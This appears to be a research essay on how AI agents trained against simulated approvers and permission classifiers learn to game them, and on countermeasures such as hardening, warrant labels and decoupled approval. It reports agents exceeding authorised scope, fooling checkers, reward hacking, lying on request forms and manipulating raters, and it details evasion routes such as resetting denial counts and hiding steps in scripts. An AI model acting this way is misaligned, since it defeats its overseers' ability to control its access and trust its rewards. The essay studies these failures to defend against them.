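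An agent might also learn to make a harmless request after every second denial, because in Codex any answer other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. It could then make nine attempts without reaching the limit of ten in 50, which would raise the expected reward to about 0.58. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports simulations in which limits on requests reduced the success of repeated asking but did not eliminate it. A fixed rule avoids the problem because it always gives the same answer to the same request. A developer could get a similar effect from a classifier by storing and reusing its first answer.

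### What happens when a model trains against a checker

The closest evidence about training comes from mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based programs with language models that check whether an answer matches the correct one. These checkers were raters, since their verdicts were the reward. Answers that the programs accepted were correct more than 99% of the time, but the programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because of an unexpected format.

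The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model to check answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of examples. But after about 450 rounds, the model being trained against it had learned to fool it with a single bracket or a long string of gibberish, so rewards jumped while the quality of the answers fell. A different checker, which gave its verdict without reasoning first, stayed reliable throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text can more easily influence the verdict when a checker writes out its reasoning.

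If this result carries over to permissions, the second stage of a system like auto mode would need the closest monitoring in training, because it reasons at length and can overturn a block. The agent would have to exploit that stage through its commands, since the classifier does not read the agent's messages. This is a conjecture based on small checkers in another field, but the result does show that an approver's accuracy on existing requests may not predict how well it resists exploitation in training.

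### Cases nobody foresaw

Suppose the summary files are corrupted and the database is the only other source of sales figures. A careful manager might let the agent read the sales columns, but the rule blocks this because the developer listed only the summary files. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points to a similar problem in earlier work with simulated users, where a rule that suited one case did not necessarily fit a later one.

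A developer can have the rule return "unsure" for unfamiliar cases and pass them to another approver, much as OpenAI requires approval for unfamiliar websites. Huang and colleagues tested a combination of this kind in mathematics. A rule checked each answer first, and a general-purpose model rechecked only the answers the rule rejected. This raised accuracy after training by 2.3 percentage points over using the rule alone.

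However, if the second approver were the original simulated manager, an agent that could recognise the cases passed to it would still gain 0.25 from persuasion in each one. A classifier that does not read the agent's messages would be safer, or the developer could leave such cases out of training.

### Context the approver cannot see

An approver that ignores the agent may miss facts that justify a request. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tries to cancel a particular computing job. If the user never named the job, the approver, a classifier, can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

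Extra context may be less useful than a clear statement of what the agent is allowed to do. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the approval systems of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks that included cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The three systems approved between 54% and 93% of actions that went beyond the permitted scope. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit that the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of the agent's commands.

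The researchers then added a statement of scope to each request, such as that the agent could delete only one user's files in one project. They resubmitted the same actions, with and without the statement:

| Approval system | Out-of-scope actions approved, without and with statement | Authorized actions blocked, without and with statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
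| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

In a further comparison of nine models, also showing them the output of earlier commands cut misses from 9% to 2% when they had the statement. Without the statement, misses went from 58% to 62%. An approver can therefore do well without the agent's arguments if it has written limits and facts from the environment, but it also has to enforce those limits. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorized and still approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible.

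The statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Statements in real use would probably help less. A developer who designs a training task can write down the task's limits, but this takes the same kind of work as producing the authority labels that Tu and Tu used.

Software can also describe the action for the approver. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models as approvers. The models caught 30% of bad requests when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read a summary generated from the action itself. Removing the agent's explanation from that summary changed little.

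### Fields the agent can shape

If the approver ignores the agent's prose, training pushes the agent to manipulate whatever the approver does read. Suppose the request form has a "purpose" box, and the rule grants database access when the purpose is a customer complaint. An agent that ticks "customer complaint" while writing the sales report gets access every time and earns 0.90, compared with 0.40 for filling in the form honestly. Lying on the form gains 0.50, twice the gain from persuading the simulated manager. The rule for the sales report avoids this because the developer supplies the task's limits and software reads the rest from the command.

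The fields also need to be specific. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested permission systems on many actions that a task did not need and measured the share they allowed, weighting harmful actions more heavily. A rule that checked only which tool the agent wanted to use allowed 35.5%, because the tool that updates a rent payment can also redirect money to a stranger. A rule that checked the exact details allowed 0.2%, but it was derived from the answer key and still blocked about 9% of the actions the tasks required. A classifier that read only the user's request and the proposed action allowed 8.1%.

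An agent can also put a dangerous step inside a script with a harmless name. Anthropic therefore instructs its classifier to judge a script by what it would do, not by how the command that runs it looks. Agents can also learn to get around a fixed penalty during training. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) penalized agents for using risky tools before they had tried safer ones enough. The safer tools in its practice environment failed the first time and worked the second. Training with these tools could teach an agent to be patient, or merely to try a safe tool twice before using a risky one.

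If a simulated user talks with the agent during training, the agent could persuade that user to write "yes, go ahead", and a classifier that reads the user's messages but not the agent's might treat this as permission. The developer can prevent this by showing the classifier only instructions that the user wrote before the agent's first message. Anthropic's auto mode addresses a related problem, which arises when one agent gives work to another and the first agent's instructions appear to the classifier as the user's. Auto mode checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with what the real user asked for.

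### Less practice at explaining a request

An agent that trains only with approvers that follow rules or do not read its arguments gets no reward for explaining a request well. But Claude Code and Codex both turn to a person when the agent can't make progress, and that person may rely on what the agent writes.

Better approval does not by itself make the agent better at authorized work. In *SudoBench* (2026), a check outside the model blocked every unauthorized action, but models given full information still failed 37–39% of authorized requests. Training the agent does not remove the need for approval either, as Tu and Tu concluded from their work on teaching agents to use less authority.

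A developer could train the agent's explanations separately by comparing its statements with a record of what it did and found. The approver would still ignore the explanations, so a false claim could not gain approval. The agent might learn to please the grader of its explanations, so the score would have to depend on whether the statements were true and complete, not on how convincing they sounded.

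## Training simulated approvers to resist persuasion

An approver that reads only a structured form cannot be swayed by the agent's wording, but it also misses any fact the form has no field for. A developer who wants the approver to consider the agent's reasons can instead train it to reject bad ones. This method, called adversarial hardening, uses the requests that fooled the approver as its next training examples.

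### The hardening loop

One round of hardening goes as follows:

1. Train the agent against the current approver, and save every request, the approver's answer and what the agent did next.
2. Collect the requests that won grants, and label each one warranted or unwarranted.
3. Retrain the approver to refuse the unwarranted requests and to go on granting the warranted ones.
4. Resume the agent's training with the new approver.
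5. Repeat until a round turns up few new unwarranted grants.

The labeller knows more than the approver did. The attempt is over, so the labeller can check the record to see whether the agent opened the payment details and whether the report needed them. The developer, who built the task, also knows whether the summary files were corrupted. Labels should be based on these facts, not on the agent's message. A labeller who believes a false claim in that message will mark the request as warranted and train the approver to believe it too.

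Before step 4, the developer must decide which version of the agent to resume training. After a full round, most of the agent's requests may be persuasive, and if the new approver still rewards persuasion even slightly, more training won't remove the habit. Resuming from a copy saved before the habit spread avoids this, but the agent then has to relearn everything else it had learned since that copy was saved.

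### Why the approver needs both kinds of example

An approver that trains only on requests it should refuse can get every example right by refusing everything. Suppose that hardening lowers the chance of a persuasive request winning the customer database from 0.6 to 0.15, while a plain request still has a chance of 0.1. The effect of wording has then fallen from 0.5 to 0.05. What happens to the address correction depends on the other half of the training data:

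| Approver | Grants persuasive request for database | Gain from persuasion | Grants address correction | Value of asking for the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original manager | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Hardened on both kinds of example | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Hardened, but refuses too much | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who tested these approvers only on unwarranted requests would choose the one that refuses everything and see no difference between the two hardened ones. Over-refusal can also push an agent to bypass the approver, which is worse than persuading it. If an unauthorized way to change the address worked half the time, it would be worth 0.5. An agent that had to choose between the two routes would ask the original manager, because asking is worth 0.72, but would bypass the manager who refuses too much.

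The examples also have to keep a request's tone from predicting whether it is warranted. If every unwarranted request is eloquent and every warranted one is terse, the approver may learn to refuse eloquent requests. An agent that carefully explained why the customer's address was wrong would then do worse than one that gave no reason. The developer can prevent this by including a plain and a persuasive version of each request and giving both the same label.

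### A small gain still points the same way

With the hardened approver, a persuasive request for the database has an expected reward of 0.475, and a plain one has 0.45. The gain from persuasion is therefore 0.025, a tenth of what it was with the original approver, so persuasive requests become more common a tenth as fast. If they took 100 updates to grow from 1% to 50% of all requests before, they would now take about 1,000.

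Random variation obscures a gain this small in any one batch. Each attempt scores 0 or 1, so the average scores of eight persuasive and eight plain attempts typically differ by about 0.25 through chance alone. With around 800 attempts of each kind, that difference falls to 0.025. But chance favours each kind of request about equally often, whereas the gain always favours persuasion, so a long enough run will still teach the agent to persuade. Soubki and colleagues note that a trait can't spread if it appears in none of the sampled actions, but an agent that has been through a round of the loop tries persuasion often.

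The 0.05 also has to be the effect of the most persuasive wording the agent can find, not the average effect. Suppose a developer tests ten arguments, and nine have no effect while the tenth raises the grant probability by 0.5. The average effect of 0.05 would suggest that the hardening worked, but the agent will find the tenth argument during training and gain the full 0.25.

### A simulated customer that resists sales tricks

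Companies that train sales agents have a practical reason to want simulators that don't give in too easily. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Meituan, a Chinese technology company, trained a simulated customer for business conversations that the agent starts. They used the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open language model. Before each reply, the simulator writes private reasoning about the agent's goal, the customer's concerns and what to do next. It also tracks the customer's trust, patience, emotion and willingness to take part.

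The simulator first learned to imitate generated conversations that included this reasoning. It was then trained with GRPO, with rewards for using the right format, staying in character, reasoning well and acting on its reasoning. One reward was for spotting a trap and turning the argument back on the agent.

The test had 220 conversations, 20 for each of 11 kinds of pressure drawn from real fraud. In some, the agent invented a deadline or appealed to money the customer had already spent. In others it hid fees in long sentences, cited a made-up authority, or stalled until an impatient customer might give in. GPT-4o wrote the conversations, human experts corrected them, and GPT-4o then rated the simulators' replies. The strategy score measures how well a simulator spots the trap and responds, for example by questioning the agent or setting conditions:

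| Simulated customer | Strategy score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 52.9 | 53.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 60.2 |
| UserLM-R1, 8 billion parameters | 60.0 | 61.6 |
| UserLM-R1, 32 billion parameters | 74.5 | 76.6 |

Much of the smaller model's improvement needed no training. Letting it reason before replying raised its strategy score from 38.3 to 48.7, and more structured reasoning about goals raised it to 53.5. Imitation then added 3.4 points, and reinforcement learning added 3.1. In the result from Huang and colleagues, however, the reasoning checker was the one that the agent learned to fool during training. These findings can both be true, because reasoning may help a simulator resist a fixed list of tricks while also giving an agent that keeps training against it more to exploit.

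Three human evaluators also compared the larger simulator's replies with Gemini 2.5 Flash's. They preferred the simulator's in 142 of the 220 conversations and Gemini's in 38. The simulator's advantage over a version without reinforcement learning was much smaller, with 67 wins, 42 losses and 111 ties.

In one conversation, an agent offers a service for 99 yuan instead of 999, with two places left and a deadline of midnight. The customer works in e-commerce and should know that such a price makes no business sense. Playing the customer, the larger UserLM-R1 asked whether the offer was a scam, while four other models accepted it. One of the four was DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning called the sales pitch far too obvious but concluded that 99 yuan was not much to lose. An approver that can recognise manipulation may therefore still grant the request, so training it to resist persuasion has to target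 the decision itself.

These scores are weaker evidence about permissions than they look. They measure the quality of replies, not how often a simulator gave in. The strategy score also closely resembles one of the training rewards. No test measured whether the simulator still accepted fair offers, so a simulated customer that suspected everyone might score very well.

Zhang and colleagues then trained sales and recruitment agents with the simulator. These agents did better than ones trained with DeepSeek-R1 as the simulated person, and the sales agents' advantage was clearest with assertive customers and those on tight budgets. This should worry a developer hardening an approver, because training against a target that is harder to persuade may make an agent better at persuading resistant people.

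### Simulators that learn from real conversations

A developer could instead look for an approver that behaves more like a real person. Most simulated people are assistant models playing a role, and developers have spent years making those models helpful. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measured how much easier this makes an agent's job in *MIMESIS*, where an agent based on GPT-5.5 handled the same customer-service tests with different users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, and in 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three leading commercial models played the user. If simulated managers are over-cooperative in the same way, an agent in training will win grants that a real manager would have refused.

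Telling the simulated approver to be difficult is a poor fix. Phan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such hand-written instructions produced exaggerated behaviour that varied with the underlying model. A simulated manager told to be strict might refuse nearly everything, or might be strict in a way peculiar to one model.

MIMESIS, the paper's own simulator, first learned to predict what people said next in real conversations with AI assistants. It then trained on conversations in which people had explained why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for well-timed use of 13 common behaviours, such as keeping a preference to itself, changing the requirements or not answering a clarifying question. Purpose-built simulators, including MIMESIS, came within 10.3 percentage points of the success rate with real people, while the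 commercial models were off by about 19 to 21 points.

The researchers also trained agents with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the simulated user. They then tested the agents with nine other simulated users on eight kinds of task, three of which were not used in training. The agents trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine users, averaging 29.5 against 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5. No people took part in that comparison, and MIMESIS learned from conversations with people seeking help, not with managers deciding who may open a database.

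A simulated approver can also be realistic and still judge badly, since real people sometimes do. Anthropic's paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through. A developer can use human data to teach an approver how managers talk, what they forget and what they bother to ask, but use carefully labelled requests to teach it what to approve.

### One approver or many

An agent that always meets the same approver can learn its quirks. *LOGIGEN*, which supplied the term "user-simulator hacking", tests this directly. Researchers at Baidu trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user. The two runs differed only in the simulator's temperature, which controls how much its replies vary. One used 0.1, where the simulator gives nearly the same reply each time, and the other used 1.0.

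The agent trained with the predictable user earned more reward in training, and sooner. The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, using a different model, GPT-4.1, as the user. On retail tasks, the score of the agent trained with the predictable user peaked around training step 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply. The agent trained with the varied user held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in the tests, the score of the agent trained with the predictable user never dropped, so a developer who tested only with the training simulator would have missed the decline.

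Reusing an approver's first answer is advised because it stops an agent from asking again until it gets lucky, but it also makes the approver's behavior easier to learn. An approver can address both problems if it keeps to its answer within a conversation but varies from one conversation to the next. Temperature adds some mild variety, and LOGIGEN suggests adding more with several underlying models, different personalities and users who interrupt.

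However, variety may encourage a more general kind of bad behaviour. Van der Weij and colleagues predict in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. In the running example, suppose ten kinds of manager take turns, and each has one weak phrase that is worth 0.25 with that manager and nothing with the others. Each phrase is then worth 0.025 on average across all conversations. A general habit of working out what the current manager wants to hear might be worth only 0.05, but it works in every conversation, so training strengthens it twice as fast as any phrase. With only two kinds of manager, each phrase would be worth 0.125 on average, and training would strengthen it faster than the habit.

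This calculation assumes that the habit carries over fully from one manager to the next and starts out as common as the phrases. The post *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking starts out rare. With enough variety, reward-seeking in the model can still dominate by the end of training.

Experiments with real models give less reason to worry. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, trained on coding tasks that offered many ways to cheat. The researchers varied the tasks so that the models would learn cheating in general and not just a few tricks. The cheating generalized only in part to new settings, and the models sometimes passed up shortcuts that the researchers thought obvious. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, but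 an attempt to replicate this with another model failed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the tendency is evidently not universal.

On this evidence, a developer should vary the approvers. LOGIGEN observed harm from too little variety, while harm from too much is a prediction with mixed support. Variety favors strategies that work on every approver, so what the approvers have in common also matters. If they all give way to a confident tone, the agent will learn to sound confident, but if only relevant facts they can check sway them all, supplying such facts is the strategy that works on every approver.

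### Testing a hardened approver

In the basic test, the developer takes unwarranted requests that the trained agent wrote, has another model rewrite each as a plain request for the same access, and sends both versions to the approver. The difference between the two grant rates is the effect of wording. Multiplying this difference by the reward value of the grant (0.5 in the sales example) gives the gain from persuasion.

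A third version of the request can help show whether the agent's claims or its tone persuaded the approver. It keeps the claims but states them without urgency or flattery. If the approver grants this version as often as the original, the claims explain the extra approvals. If the approver grants it no more often than the plain version, the tone explains them. Ordinary justifications have misled judges as much as deliberately persuasive ones, so testing only tone could miss most of the problem.

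Warranted requests need the same treatment, but the expected result differs. Removing the flattery from a request to correct an address should not affect the approver's decision, but removing the explanation of what is wrong with the address should make the approver less likely to grant the request. An approver that is unaffected by either change is ignoring relevant reasons as well as flattery.

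A developer needs more requests to detect a small difference in grant rates than a large one. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 15% and 10% takes nearly 700 requests in each wording, while the original difference, between 60% and 10%, takes about a dozen.

The next step is to send the same versions to approvers that were not used in the hardening. If persuasive wording works only on the training approver, the agent has learned one model's quirks, as in LOGIGEN. If it works on all of them, the agent has learned something closer to general persuasion, which is more likely to work on people. Good results with held-out models still need to be checked with people. Phan and colleagues describe a study by Suh and colleagues that changed only the simulator used in training, then tested the resulting assistants with 283 people. A similar study of permissions could show each person one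 randomly chosen version of a request and compare their decisions with those of a reviewer who had the full record.

All of these tests use existing requests, but the agent will keep learning and may find a way past an approver that did well on them, as happened with Huang and colleagues' checker. A tougher test is to freeze the hardened approver, train a new agent against it for longer than the real run will last, and repeat the neutral-wording test at intervals.

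An agent might also pass by asking plainly only because it expects a hardened manager to see through anything else. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a similar case, in which a reward-seeking model considers cheating on a coding test and decides against it because a grader would probably notice. The held-out approvers should therefore include some who are obviously credulous. If the agent's requests become pushier with them, hardening has only taught it to hold back when it expects persuasion to fail.

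### What hardening costs

Each round repeats some or all of the agent's training, which already takes a lot of compute. LOGIGEN's main agents trained for 1,000 steps, with 64 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task, for a total of 512,000 conversations of up to 50 turns. Restarting the agent's training in each of five rounds would take more than 2.5 million conversations. Each conversation takes more compute if the approver reasons before it answers.

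New examples also become harder to find as the approver improves. Adding 1,000 mistaken grants to the database takes about 1,670 persuasive requests at a grant rate of 60%, and about 6,670 at 15%. Plain requests succeed 10% of the time, so about two-thirds of the grants at the 15% rate would have happened without any persuasion. The developer still wants to correct those mistakes, but training on them doesn't help the approver resist arguments.

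Training an approver to resist persuasion can also make it less realistic. UserLM-R1 earned reward for counter-attacking, which suits a customer facing a fraudster. A simulated manager who responded to every request that way would give the agent little experience of ordinary conversations, in which a colleague asks a sensible question and wants a straight answer. The agent might learn to include far more evidence than each request needs, or to avoid asking where it could.

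The hardest problem is that each round removes only the arguments the approver has learned to reject. Suppose false urgency raises the grant probability by 0.5, an invented order from a senior manager by 0.3, and a made-up technical need by 0.2. The agent will mostly learn urgency. Once the approver rejects urgency, the invented order raises the grant probability most, and after that the technical need. The gain falls each time, but the arguments that survive are the hardest to detect. Similarly, after Williams and colleagues vetoed a chatbot's false booking claims, the chatbot talked users out of booking.

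Some false claims will get past the labeller as well as the approver. Suppose the agent writes that the finance director wants the sales figures broken down by household, which would require home addresses. If nothing in the simulated company records what the finance director wants, neither the approver nor the labeller can show that the claim is false. The request may then go into the training data as warranted, and the next approver will learn to grant it. A developer can give the approver a way to check, such as a simulated finance director who answers messages, or can label every request that depends on an uncheckable claim as one to refuse. The second option will also turn down some requests whose claims are true.

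## Decoupling approval from the agent's action and from the outcome reward

Even a hardened approver grants some requests that it should refuse. Instead of hardening the approver, a developer can change how a grant affects the agent's reward. With warrant labels, the agent gets no reward for success that depended on an unwarranted grant. Decoupled approval replaces the outcome reward with scores from a rater, who scores an action sampled separately from the one the agent carries out.

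### Paying as if the manager had refused

With warrant labels, whoever writes a training task records which permissions are warranted. The rater uses these labels, but the approver, a simulated manager, never sees them. It still reads the agent's arguments and may give in to them. The agent earns the usual outcome reward after a warranted grant, but after an unwarranted one it earns only what it would have earned without the grant, which averages 0.40 in the sales example.

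If a correct report written with the database earned a reward of 0.40 and a wrong one earned nothing, the average would be 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36, so the agent would earn slightly less with the database than without it. A flat 0.40 for every report would remove that difference but give the agent no reason to write a good one. A reward of 0.444 for a correct report and nothing for a wrong one solves both problems, since 0.9 × 0.444 is about 0.40.

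Some labels will be wrong. Let e be the share of unwarranted grants that the labels mark as warranted. Access to the database is then worth 0.5e on average instead of 0.5. Persuasion still raises the probability of a grant by 0.5, so

gain from persuasion = 0.5e × 0.5 = 0.25e.

| Share mislabelled (e) | Reward for a plain request | Reward for a persuasive request | Gain from persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
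| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.430 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 | 0.415 | 0.490 | 0.075 |
| 1 (same as no labels) | 0.450 | 0.700 | 0.250 |

If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the gain is 0.025, the same as after hardening. Labels reduce the reward value of the grant and hardening reduces the effect of wording, so using both would cut the gain to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

Asking for permission to make the address correction is still worth 0.72, and a clear explanation can still add 0.18, because the permission is labeled as warranted. If a tenth of such requests were wrongly labeled as unwarranted, the agent would earn nothing for them, and the average value of asking would fall to 0.648.

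### The theory behind the baseline

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give a general account of this kind of reward. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what state it should be in and an agent could do harm by deliberately changing it. Their method rewards an action for its effects on the outcome, except those that pass through the delicate part. To calculate the reward, the designer sets the delicate part to the state it would have been in after some default action.

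In a toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but it is blocked by a person whom the agent can push into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. If the designer calculates rewards as though the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

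In the sales example, the delicate part is whether the manager has opened the database, and the default action is not asking. Every request, however it is worded, then earns the reward the agent would have earned without access. The agent has no reason to argue for the database but would still use it if somebody had already opened it. If the rule applied to every grant, the agent would earn nothing for correcting the address, since it can't do that without permission. The labels avoid this by restricting the rule to unwarranted grants.

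Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that over several steps, experience alone isn't enough to determine what the reward would have been without the delicate part's influence, because an attempt can't both have and lack a grant. In a simulation, however, the developer can copy the attempt at the moment of an unwarranted grant, refuse the request in the copy, and give the agent the reward the copy earns. This takes more computing than a fixed estimate, but a fixed estimate may be wrong. If the developer set the baseline at 0.50 instead of 0.40, each unwarranted grant would be worth 0.10 and the gain from persuasion would be 0.05, even with perfect labels.

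The baseline also has to cover the whole reward. Suppose training penalizes long attempts and the database saves the agent a lot of work. Even if the agent were rewarded only 0.40 for the report, it would still have a reason to ask for the database, because a shorter attempt would reduce the penalty.

Removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the agent is unlikely to do the same damage by accident. In a simulated recommendation service, the path-specific reward slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, if a manager is careless with plain requests, an agent that gains nothing from the database might still get access often.

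### What labels cost

A label is rarely a simple yes or no for each permission. If the summary files are corrupted, reading the sales columns of the database might be warranted, but reading the payment details would not be. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) offers a workable format, in which each test task has a contract that separately lists the user's instruction, the completion criteria and the actions outside the agent's authority. For the sales report, the criteria would require correct figures, and the excluded actions would include opening home addresses and payment details.

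Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 attempts at these tasks. In matched pairs of tasks, they did so at similar rates whether the action caused direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%). A labeller who marked only harmful actions as unwarranted would therefore miss many cases.

For the research organization Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments. Several said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. If writing and checking the labels added $100 to the cost of a $1,000 task, labelling 10,000 tasks would cost $1 million. That $100 is small compared with the cost of computing, which Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates at about $2,400 per task. Ensuring quality may be harder than paying for the labels, since interviewees said the main obstacle to producing more tasks was managing the people who write them and checking their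 work.

Error rates in other datasets suggest that an e of 0.1 would be respectable. Gupta and Joshi report mistakes in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a coding test, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of graded steps in mathematical reasoning. It is often less clear whether a permission is warranted than whether a calculation is right.

A developer could save money by having a language model label each grant afterwards. On one mathematics test in the same survey, a checker model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. At that error rate, the gain from persuasion would be 0.084. Another checker, which worked without reference answers, caught 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% as the model writing them got stronger. Labels written before training don't deteriorate this way, because the agent's writing can't affect them.

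These labels can go out of date, however. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) wrote an access policy as a program and ran it on all 124,416 situations it could face. Deleting one rule changed between 2.3% and 10.1% of the decisions, depending on the rule. If a company tightened its rules on payment data halfway through a project, a similar share of its labels could be wrong, all for the same kind of request.

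### Finding the mislabelled cases

As with the few credulous managers, the average gain can be small even when the gain in some cases is much larger. If all the wrong labels are on quarterly reports, persuasion gains 0.25 on those reports and nothing elsewhere, whether or not the agent understands the labels.

An agent can also choose what to ask for. If unlisted permissions count as warranted, an agent earns full reward for requesting a database backup that the author forgot to list. Treating all unlisted permissions as unwarranted prevents this, but an agent then earns nothing extra for meeting a real need that nobody foresaw.

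A checker that ignores irrelevant material can teach a model to pad its answers. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain access policy decisions. One flawed checker rewarded explanations that cited enough facts to settle the decision, even if they also cited irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite nearly everything, and its score from that checker reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with an exact checker instead raised the true score to 0.871. A label that approved any request containing a warranted permission would have the same flaw. The agent could ask in one message to correct an address and to read the payment records, so the rater should judge each permission in a grant separately.

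Occasional careful checks give only limited protection against a faulty checker. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested alternating a faulty checker with a perfect one during training. Using the perfect checker on one training step in ten was mostly enough when the fault had only stalled progress, but preventing the worst failures required using it on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct answers.

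In the sales example, perfect labels on a tenth of the steps would similarly lower the average gain only from 0.025 to 0.0225. The developer would do better to use each check to correct a label for the rest of training, and to check mainly grants that earned the full reward, because these include any unwarranted grants that the labels missed. A sudden rise in requests for one kind of permission would also be worth checking.

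### Scoring an action the agent did not take

Warrant labels assume that the agent can't influence the rater. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes how this can fail when people provide the feedback. A personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction could make the user dependent on addictive games, because someone with predictable tastes is easier to please. The ratings would rise even though the user had never wanted to become dependent.

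In the same year, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a remedy. Approval here means a rater's score for an action, not a grant, and the score takes long-term consequences into account. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the current situation, s.
2. It samples an action, a, from its policy. Independently, it samples a query, k, from the same policy.
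3. It carries out a, which may affect the rater as well as everything else.
4. The rater scores k.
5. The update makes k more or less probable, depending on the score, and ignores a.

In symbols, the update is

θ ← θ + α × (observed score of k) × ∇ log π(k | s).

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, α the step size, and π(k | s) the probability of k in situation s. Moving the parameters in the direction of the last term makes k more probable.

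Suppose the model has gone through all the summary files and drafts two possible next moves. One is to send the manager a flattering request for the database, and the other is to keep working from the files. The model sends the request, while the rater scores the other draft. If the manager opens the database and the report succeeds, the request gets no credit, because training never updates on the action taken. The later reward can't reinforce the scored draft either, because the model didn't carry it out.

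### Why the manipulation cancels

Let δ(s, k) be the score that the rater would give without any manipulation, and let c be the amount by which the agent's action has shifted the rater's scores. The proof assumes that c is the same for every query. The expected update is then proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)]
= E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last term is a product of two averages because c depends on the action and the agent samples the query independently of it. The second average is zero:

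E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) × ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all possible queries add up to 1, so a bonus c shared by every query can't make them all more probable. On average, the bonus cancels out and leaves the update that an honest rater would have produced. If the queried action k were the same as the action taken a, c would depend on k, the average would no longer split into a product, and training would favour actions that raise c.

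For example, let true approval be 0.6 for staying in scope and 0.2 for an unwarranted request. Suppose that sending a flattering request puts the rater in a generous mood, which adds 0.5 to whatever it scores next:

| Action taken | Score if the query is to stay in scope | Score if the query is the unwarranted request |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in scope | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Sends the flattering request | 1.1 | 0.7 |

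Ordinary training always scores the action the agent took, so it compares 0.6 for staying in scope with 0.7 for making the request, and reinforces the request. Decoupled approval uses all four combinations of action taken and action scored. Staying in scope scores 0.4 higher than making the request, whichever action the agent took.

### Persuasion inside the request

The result changes if the flattery works only through the request's own text. The rater reads that text when it scores the request, so the request gets 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 and staying in scope gets 0.6, regardless of what the agent did in the meantime. Training then reinforces the persuasive request just as it would without decoupling.

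Arguments for a permission are usually meant to make one request look better, without improving the rater's opinion of every alternative. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the kind of persuasion that matters most with simulated approvers.

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. Their example is "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score only of queries about the same action. An agent might tell the rater that requests for the database always deserve top marks. Suppose this adds 0.5 to later scores for the request and nothing to other scores. If the agent takes this action with probability q, the request's average score is 0.2 + 0.5q, which exceeds 0.6 only when q is above 0.8. When q is lower, training makes the action rarer. Decoupling could therefore work against self-aggrandizing actions that start out rare. Uesato and colleagues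 suspect this but have not proved it in general.

A false claim earlier in the conversation can still affect the rater's scores when the query is sampled separately. If the claim has convinced the rater that the finance director wants figures by household, the rater may raise its score for the database request from 0.2 to 0.7 while keeping its other scores the same.

A developer can reduce the problem by giving the rater a neutral description of each action instead of the agent's own words. In the example, this returns the request's score to 0.2. But the fix would also work without decoupling, and it has the same drawback as an approver that doesn't read arguments.

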